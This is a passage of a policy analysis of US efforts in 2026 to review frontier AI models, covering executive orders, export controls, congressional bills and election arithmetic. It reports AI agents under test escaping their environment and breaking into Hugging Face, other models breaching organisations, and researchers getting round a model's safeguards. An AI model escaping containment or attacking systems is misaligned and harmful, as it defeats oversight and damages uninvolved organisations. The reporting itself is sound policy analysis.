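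Dietary supplements are stronger evidence against the theory that harm leads to review. In 1989, contaminated batches of L-tryptophan, a supplement people took for sleep, made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed over 30. The FDA planned tighter control of supplements. Manufacturers and their customers organised one of the largest letter-writing campaigns Congress had seen, and in 1994 it passed a law that kept supplements exempt from approval before sale. The harm was sudden and deadly, and officials had traced it to a single manufacturer, but millions of people liked the products and thought the government was trying to take them away. With cosmetics and supplements included, three or four of eight proposals led to a lasting law, and that share would change again as more forgotten cases were found.

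Investigators could also find the cause of most of these harms. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison in Massengill's medicine within days of the first reports, and inspectors used sales slips to trace individual bottles. Thalidomide caused a rare and visible deformity, and vinyl chloride caused a cancer so unusual that a few cases at one factory were enough to raise the alarm. But a patient who gets a wrong laboratory test result may never learn of it, which helps to explain why laboratory review never gained a large public following.

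The drug cases are a fair guide only to AI harms that would be easy to trace, such as an agent breaking into a company's network and leaving logs. Other harms, such as a model's contribution to a weapon built with help from many sources, would be harder to trace, as with the laboratory tests.

Tests on a few animals, or a look at the published research, would have shown that Massengill's solvent was poisonous. Inspectors therefore had a simple answer when companies asked what review would achieve. Nobody has an equally simple and reliable test for whether a frontier model will do serious damage after release, so supporters of AI review have to argue for a method of review as well as for making it mandatory.

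## Ask whether a more capable model has reopened the question

Congress passed the laws on drugs, devices and chemicals after products had injured people, but the Trump administration seems to have taken up review of AI models in the spring of 2026 because a company had built a model with a new and alarming ability. If capability alone can bring back a rejected idea, this may happen often, because developers release stronger models several times a year. Between April and August the administration floated a compulsory review, retreated to a voluntary one, declined to sign it, signed it after all, and then used compulsion under a different law.

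### Mythos and the early plans

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Mythos could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which would greatly shorten the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company gave it to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

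Testers disagreed about how far ahead Mythos was. The UK's AI Security Institute found it the most capable model on cybersecurity tasks, though not dramatically better than others in every evaluation. The security firm AISLE found that open-source models could detect many of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Both results appear in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, which also describes an early May *New York Times* report about a possible executive order.

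According to that report, White House staff had briefed leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a process for examining models before public release. A working group of officials and executives would develop the procedures. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but without the power to block them. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation".

E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reports that the administration floated a mandatory version of the review, then distanced itself from it within the month. No text of that version is public, so we don't know exactly what the administration dropped.

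Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was getting access to models through voluntary agreements. EY reported that the department announced CAISI's agreements with several leading developers on 5 May.

### The signing that Trump called off

On the evening of 19 May the White House began briefing industry officials on a draft order. Under the draft, developers would voluntarily offer their most capable models for review up to 90 days before release. Companies pushed to cut the period to 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare.

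Most accounts give the main role to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. Officials had thought he supported the order.

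Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sacks spoke with Trump on Wednesday night. Lawfare puts the call on Thursday morning, as does an AFP report carried in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which also draws on Politico. AFP adds that Sacks had begun raising his concerns the night before. Thursday morning is therefore the better-supported time for the decisive call.

Accounts conflict over whether Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, helped persuade Trump not to sign the executive order. The *Washington Post* reported that last-minute calls from both men and Sacks persuaded him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the *Post*'s claim false and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about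 Zuckerberg.

Semafor described a less direct route, in which Musk and others won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. That would explain how Musk influenced the decision without an early call to Trump, but it doesn't fit his statement that he still did not know what the order contained. The press accounts rely on unnamed sources, and both denials come from people with an interest in the answer. The evidence supports saying that Sacks intervened before the decision and that the other two spoke to Trump at some point that week, but it doesn't settle whether they changed Trump's mind.

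Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump urging him to sign the order and calling for more oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting.

An executive order needs only one signature, so a single well-connected objector can stop it within hours. Needing only one signature also made this order easy to revive, and Trump signed a revised version in private twelve days later, on 2 June.

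### The May draft and the June order

Gizmodo published the leaked draft in full. The signed text appeared on 5 June as Executive Order 14409, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That date, which some summaries may give, is the date of publication. Set side by side, the section on frontier models differs as follows:

| Provision | Draft of 21 May | Order of 2 June |
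|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer shares a model with "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Test that identifies covered models | Classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", due within 60 days | Same |
| Who designates a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Same |
| Commerce Department's part | Officials consult the director of NIST, its standards institute | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
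| Licensing | The section authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting | Same |

The other changes are minor rewordings, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, identifies the same two notable differences. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

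Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. Agencies test the model's hacking ability against the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides. The developer may then lend the model to the government, and together they choose trusted partners, who get early access to better secure critical infrastructure.

The choice of the NSA drew attention because it is an intelligence agency, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) contrasted it with a civilian body such as NIST. Because the benchmark in Trump's order is classified, a company has to ask whether the order applies to it, whereas under Biden's 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, a company could tell whether it had to report by counting its own computing operations.

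The licensing clause is narrower than the ban some press reports describe. It states that nothing in "this section" should be read as authorising a mandatory requirement. It does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws, and a later section of the order preserves them. Commerce used one of these powers ten days after the signing.

### The framework of August

The order's 60-day deadline fell on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that White House staff went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August, and that the companies agreed to it.

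The administration did not publish the framework. The benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework is not, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. By September, even the companies involved were working largely from memory because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

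What is known comes from people whom the White House briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are excluded.
- During the 30 days the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.
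- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

White House staff reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix problems. The framework also has no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, an omission that became more prominent after AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

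The secrecy makes it hard to place the framework on the scale of duties. The order sets out when a company may submit a model and allows it to refuse. Outsiders know only roughly which models are covered, and neither the order nor the press accounts explain what happens if a test goes badly.

### Compulsion through export law

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general sale at the time, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

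The directive did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off as well because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

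Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal mechanism, an "is-informed" letter that the department can send to notify a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation that covers items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

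The law firm thought the public record gave some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, since the models reportedly had offensive abilities. It had more doubts about the legal reasoning. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite position on remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to grant this power, which suggests that the department lacked it. Commerce had also never used the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country.

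A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. With the controls now lifted, a court may never rule on these questions.

The controls ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown places this one week after the original letter, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* gives the same start and end dates for the controls. They lasted 18 days, although DW rounds this to about three weeks.

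Anthropic had to change its product first. It trained new classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, which it said would stop the reported techniques 99.9% of the time. CAISI tested them, according to CyberScoop. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His words describe licensing, though the government applied it after release, to one developer, under a law on exports. The directive was much stricter than anything in the draft that Trump had declined to sign three weeks earlier, but it did not bring back mandatory review because it created no standing duty for other companies.

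OpenAI faced milder pressure. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked for the limited release after seeing the company's plans and the model's capabilities, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Press reports describe more control, with the administration approving customers case by case, according to TechSpot, which cites The Information. The Next Web (2026) called it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. None of these sources mentions a legal order, but Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a company's newest model, and OpenAI could hardly have ignored that.

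### Was Mythos the cause?

The best evidence that capability drove the change is the wording of the June order, which defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability alone. The order has no threshold for computing power and does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control, all of which Biden's order covered in some way. Hacking was the ability that Mythos had made famous, though officials who wanted general oversight of AI may have kept the scope narrow to win Trump's signature.

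The timing fits as well. The administration had revoked Biden's order on its first day and then campaigned against AI regulation, yet it was discussing review within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The NSA had already used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software. AFP reported that concern about the model was part of the reason for the new order. However, Tom's Hardware noted that the *New York Times* named Mythos as the cause without quoting a source to confirm it.

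Other things had changed too. Sacks, the administration's most prominent opponent of AI rules, left his post in late March, shortly before the Mythos announcement. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took a larger part in AI policy. In April they met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and both sides called the meeting "productive". Sacks stopped the signing from outside the government, so he could probably have stopped the drafting from inside it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the politics shifted at the same time, so the effects of the new model and of Sacks's departure can't be separated.

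Hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation, at least for the export controls. In February the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk. A grudge could explain why Commerce acted so abruptly over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. It does not explain the limits on OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the government. Both companies, however, had models with strong hacking skills. On one test of exploiting software flaws, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output.

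Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, possibly because of the old quarrel, or because Fable 5 was already on sale and Sol was not.

Capability explains much less about the twelve days between the two texts. Mythos was just as capable on 21 May, when Trump declined to sign, as on 2 June, when he signed. The only substantial concession in the text was the shorter access period. Sacks's main worry, that a voluntary process would become mandatory, applied equally to both versions. The new model seems to have put review on the agenda, while bargaining within Trump's circle decided when he would sign and how long the access period would be.

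Capability alone also does not easily explain why the August framework excluded open models. If the danger is that hackers will get a tool for finding flaws, a capable open model is more worrying than a closed one, because its developer cannot take it back after release. AISLE's findings suggest that open models already had some of this ability. The administration presumably had other reasons for the exemption, such as protecting American open-model developers or respecting the limits of what it could control.

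Anthropic also publicly declared Mythos too dangerous to release, which gave officials a reason to act and some political cover. If it had quietly released an equally capable model, the government might have taken months to notice. Someone judging whether the next model will reopen the question should look at what its developer says about it as well as its test scores.

The kind of ability also affects how quickly the government responds. It already had agencies that understood hacking, and testers can check whether a model's attack on a piece of software works. The government would probably respond more slowly to a model that was unusually good at persuading people, because no American agency has the job of measuring that ability and the harm would be harder to demonstrate.

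### Why the review stayed voluntary in name

Trump's own views were part of the reason. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation", and he said publicly that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He could sign a voluntary order without openly reversing that position.

The law was another obstacle, because an order could not have made review compulsory without a statute behind it.

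Officials also had less need to make review mandatory because the leading developers were already voluntarily giving CAISI access to their models, much as makers of genetically modified foods had consulted the FDA. Unlike the FDA, though, the administration in June 2026 could punish a company that disappointed it, and had already done so.

As a substitute for a review law, though, export control has a serious gap. Commerce could not have used this directive to keep Americans from using Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from its other users. A developer with reliable nationality checks could keep selling at home during a dispute, although losing foreign customers and staff would still be expensive.

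### Critics on both sides

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, complained that the June order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Tech Policy Press. He was right that it required nothing of developers. Its binding instructions apply to federal agencies and mostly concern the security of government systems, recruitment and the prosecution of hackers. A critic could add that the framework leaves out open models and public reporting of incidents.

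Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected from the other direction. He called the order a win for "the military-industrial complex" and its voluntarism a "fiction". He expected such open-ended orders to give officials more ways to control how developers build and use AI, possibly including what models may say.

Within four weeks of the signing, the government had restricted the release of models from two leading developers, which seems to support Thierer. But the government used export law against Anthropic, and Commerce could have sent the same letter if Trump had never signed the order. OpenAI's example supports Thierer better. The company accepted limits partly because it hoped to settle a "repeatable process" for future releases under the order, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to volunteer.

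## Ask whether an accident has changed the votes

The model that alarmed the White House in the spring had hurt nobody. In July 2026, AI systems attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, an event more like those that led to the drug laws. Two bills followed within ten days, and their sponsors cited the attack as a reason, though some of the bills' text was written before it. No federal bill on frontier models became law before the November election.

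### The incidents that reached Congress

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September AP reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. None of these intrusions caused mass casualties.

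### What the bills would have required

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft on 4 June. By late June, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) had reported that the draft ["already faces opposition"]. On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which took its rules for frontier models from the draft.

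The FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to hire a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge how well they controlled catastrophic risks. Developers would have had up to a year to do so after Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. The assessor would have had access to unredacted records and reported at least every six months, regardless of when models were released. The act would not have required anyone to submit a model to the government before release.

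The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

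The Secretary could use this power only against a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An official who wanted to act on the Hugging Face attack would have had to argue that the next one might be far worse. The bill's reporting duty fits the attack better. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI's report would have been due around 23 July.

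Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training would cost over $100 million in computing. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The request would fail if the department did not reply within five days. Delay would therefore favour the government, whereas it favoured the company under the drug law of 1938.

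In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an unpublished draft that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan, relaying Reuters, reports that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have.

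| Proposal | Who must submit a model | When | Who reviews | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Nobody; developers publish reports | Before or at deployment | Private auditors with a licence | Its contents list no such power |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Nobody; the largest developers open their records to an assessor | At least every six months | Private assessor with a licence | By emergency order, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
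| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Nobody | After an incident | Department of Homeland Security | Only by shutdown after an incident |
| Senate draft, mid-September | Developers of the most advanced models | Not settled | In dispute | Yes, subject to a court challenge |

Another bill would have given the government access to a model for 45 days before its release. It came closer to review before release than the two House bills did. Cruz blocked it on 29 September by objecting on the Senate floor. Trump's unsigned order of May had set the period at 90 days, and the order he signed in June set it at 30, but both let developers choose whether to give access.

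### Which text is older than the attack

House drafters stamp each version of a bill with the date. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Unless Lieu had private information about the break-in, the text was not a response to it.

The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as a response to recent events. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that the bill deals with the problems behind two recent incidents, the Hugging Face attack and the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report that Lieu reposted, says he and Moran introduced the bill "in light of" OpenAI's admission. The attack may well explain why they introduced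 it that week and why reporters noticed.

The bill doesn't clearly cover the attack, because it counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in the middle of a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The text was probably not written with the attack in mind, because it leaves this point unsettled.

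The FRONTIER Act is harder to date. Its text is stamped 22 July, six days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so its drafters had time to react. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, lists no section on emergency orders, but the FRONTIER Act adds one. It also adds cyber weapons to the dangers covered and requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls.

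Two events fall between the two versions, and the emergency orders look more like a reaction to the export-control dispute than to the attack. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Commerce shut foreigners out of Claude Fable 5 by a private letter, with as little as ninety minutes' notice, and calls for Congress to create a public process. The FRONTIER Act would require emergency orders to have written reasons, an expiry date and, except in the most urgent cases, notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. That clause protects developers from another shutdown like June's and has little to do with escaped agents. It would also have been very difficult to write a section this detailed in the six days after the disclosure.

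Other federal work on AI security was under way before July. In late June, the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a text that would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department.

The clearest example of a proposal prompted by the attack came a month later. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the act, wanted to add rules on containing models during development and get the bill through committee in September. This suggests he did not think the July text dealt properly with the attack.

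### Whether anyone changed sides

Congress held no recorded vote on any of these bills before the election, so it is impossible to compare members' votes before and after the attack. The next best evidence is who sponsored the bills.

The June draft had two sponsors, one from each party. The FRONTIER Act had six, with Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Subramanyam joining. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), only Houchin plainly refers to the attack, saying it happened "just this week". Peters recalls supporting the June draft so that its authors could develop a better bill. Franklin praises the new version for limiting its duties to the biggest spenders, a change unrelated to security. Houchin is therefore the only new sponsor the attack might have won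 over, though she may have decided earlier and used the news to make her case.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions about the attack. He had wanted federal control of AI since 2023, so the attack did not change his position. Cruz is more likely to have been swayed by it. He had led the push for a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would let the federal government stop a model.

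Even so, the attack does not seem to have moved Cruz quickly. He had planned a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, for before the August recess, but he cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he was still saying only that the committee might hold one. When the Senate talks became public, people close to them told Semafor that the main motive was a different event, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. LaCasse relays their account in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

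If the sources are right, one man's warning did more in the Senate than the attack had done in eight weeks. But they were anonymous, and the resignation was in the news that week. Cruz also had an older reason to negotiate. The draft would override some state AI laws, which he had tried and failed to do in 2025, and he may have accepted a power to block dangerous models to win Democratic votes.

Polls are little help in measuring the effect. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but it gave no date for the survey, which may have preceded the attack. Support for regulation was already high well before the attack. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if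 that slowed development.

More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll on 3 November that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues report. The question combines two subjects, and many people who worry about a data centre are thinking of electricity bills. Still, it measures how much the subject matters to voters, and legislators tend to heed that more than general approval. Without a comparable figure from before July, we can't tell how much of that concern was new.

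### Why nothing passed before the election

Hugging Face's disclosure came only 110 days before the election, and Congress was away for many of those days. The FRONTIER Act also had to go through two House committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action by 9 September beyond the referral of 23 July. According to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said on 6 August that he wanted his bill passed "this year", which included the weeks after the election.

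The Senate talks started too late. On 10 September, Semafor's sources thought their bill could be ready the following week and called it the only realistic chance before the election. On 16 September, Everett and Gold called the window "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, who was promoting his own proposal for a company-controlled kill switch, thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely between the election and the new Congress.

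The main substantive dispute was over preemption. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws it targeted. The bill would have stopped states from adding obligations on transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. In the same weeks, California extended its own rules. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent bodies to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 had been before the legislature since 2025, so it too predates the attack.

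California's laws made a federal compromise harder because they gave companies another reason to want a single national standard, and meant Democrats would give up more state law by agreeing to one. Trahan moved towards the states' side in November.

The bill could still go through committee after Cruz objected on 29 September, the day technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord, so his objection explains less than it first appears to. But Cruz chaired the committee that handled most AI legislation, so he had a large say over that route too. He was also negotiating his own bill. Passing somebody else's review bill without preemption would have given Democrats much less reason to accept preemption in his.

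### Whether this was a focusing event

The Hugging Face attack meets most of the conditions in Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which does not require deaths. It was sudden, lasting three days, and nothing like it had become public before. It harmed one identifiable company and suggested what similar agents might do to a hospital or a power grid. Officials and the public learned who was responsible within about a week. The Anthropic breaches fit less well, because some were more than three months old when the company disclosed them. Each new disclosure also makes such incidents look less rare, although a series of disclosures may keep the subject in the news longer than a single attack would.

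The attack had no victims who could testify. Congress heard from parents after the sulfanilamide deaths, but voters don't readily identify with a software company that has had a security breach. Even some supporters of regulation did not treat the July attack as the disaster. In Lieu's announcement, a week after the attack became public, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised him for acting "before a crisis forces the question". The statement may have been prepared in advance, but nobody changed it.

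The attack also supports rules on containment, internal use and incident reporting much better than it supports review before release. OpenAI's agents did the damage while the company was testing them, so an examination shortly before public release might have come too late. Supporters of such review can argue that outside examiners would notice dangerous behaviour that a developer misses, but the case for containment follows more directly from the attack. An accident may therefore lead Congress to return to AI regulation without reviving the duty it once rejected.

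By early December 2026, only four and a half months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a law. Congress has sometimes acted faster, but more often slower. Roosevelt signed the drug act about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths became known, and the thalidomide scandal led to a law within three months. Ford signed the chemicals act more than two years after the vinyl chloride cancers became known and more than a year after the Kepone poisonings.

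A comparison of the bills' progress is more discouraging. Before the sulfanilamide deaths, the Senate had passed Copeland's drug bill twice. Both chambers had passed chemicals bills before vinyl chloride made the news. When the Hugging Face attack became public, neither chamber had passed a bill on the safety of frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act did not yet have a number. Its supporters still had to find a majority, agree on preemption and choose a reviewer. If attention to an accident lasts a year or two, as it did in most of Birkland's cases, they have until some time between July 2027 and July 2028 to do this.

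## Count what a change of political control makes possible

On 3 November 2026 American voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Supporters of mandatory review have gained control of the committees that stalled their bills, but Donald Trump can still veto any bill that passes until his term ends in January 2029.

### What a new president does to old orders

Executive orders are the easiest place to measure the effect of a change of control, because a president can revoke one without anyone else's approval. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), Thrower followed orders year by year from 1937 to 2013 and tested what raised the chance that a president would revoke one in a given year. Some conditions are fixed when an order is signed, such as whether the other party holds Congress at the time. Others change later, above all who is president. She found that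 both kinds mattered.

Lowande and Poznansky repeated Thrower's analysis with corrected data in *Executive Action that Lasts*. Thrower had credited 65 revocations to the wrong president, for example, because they fell in years when the presidency changed hands. Correcting such errors made little difference, but the method was fragile. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 cancelled more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in the original data, and his White House called them obsolete or inactive. By adding or dropping control variables, Lowande and Poznansky could make the effect of divided government positive, negative or too small to distinguish from zero. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

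Their own, simpler test was whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. About 11% of orders were revoked in that period, and the chance was roughly 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party.

James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017), found that presidents since Truman had reversed 508 of their predecessors' 4,244 orders, or 12%. Their highest total for any president is 64, so they must have left out most of Reagan's mass cancellation. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on when presidents alter orders, reports that 31% of orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were revoked. Pfiffner and Lee also found that a change of party made little difference, with an average of 7.8 reversals a year after one and 7.1 otherwise. They suspect this is because most orders deal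 with routine administration.

Contested orders are at greater risk than a general rate of 11% or 15% suggests. Reagan barred federal money for foreign organisations that advised on abortion. Bill Clinton cancelled the rule, George W. Bush restored it and Barack Obama cancelled it again. The general rate would also have badly underestimated the danger to Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The order lasted less than 15 months, even though Biden signed it while Republicans held the House, which should have pushed him towards a moderate and therefore durable text.

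An order's content also affects how long it lasts. Orders that move or assign government property and staff are harder to undo. Presidents have revoked 21% of them, compared with 30% of other orders. A duty to send the government reports is easier to undo because a successor can end it with one line. An office with staff and equipment is harder to get rid of, and Trump's Commerce Department kept CAISI after he cancelled Biden's order. Someone who wants review to survive the next change of president might do better to build up the testing office than to strengthen the wording of an order.

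The November election did not change the presidency, so the June 2026 order remains in force. Congress could cancel it only by passing a law, which Trump would presumably veto. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when the opposing party holds Congress or when many voters disapprove of them, which is a modest reason to expect Trump to leave his voluntary framework roughly as it is. A large change by executive order is next likely in January 2029.

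### The votes after November 2026

By 3 December, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans are the favourites in the remaining two seats, which go to runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December, so the House will probably divide 260 to 175. The Senate will divide 56 to 44.

A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House, so the Democratic leadership can lose 42 of its members and still pass one. The table shows how many Republican votes a review bill would need to get past a filibuster (60 senators) or override a veto (67 senators and 290 representatives), first with all Democrats in favour and then with some against. The defections are hypothetical and involve roughly the same share of Democrats in each chamber.

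| Democrats voting no | Republicans needed for 60 in the Senate | For 67 in the Senate | For 218 in the House | For 290 in the House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 senators, 15 representatives | 7 | 14 | 0 | 45 |
| 6 senators, 30 representatives | 10 | 17 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 senators, 45 representatives | 14 | 21 | 3 | 75 |

If every Democrat voted for it, an override would need a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about a sixth of the House's. In the last row, it would need nearly half of the Senate's Republicans and more than 40% of the House's. A bill that splits the Democrats could therefore pass the House easily and still have no realistic chance of surviving a veto.

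A veto would be harder to override in the Senate than in the House. Trump needs only 34 senators to sustain it, so ten of the 44 Republicans could vote against him and the veto would still stand. It would stand even if the House voted overwhelmingly to override, because both chambers have to do so.

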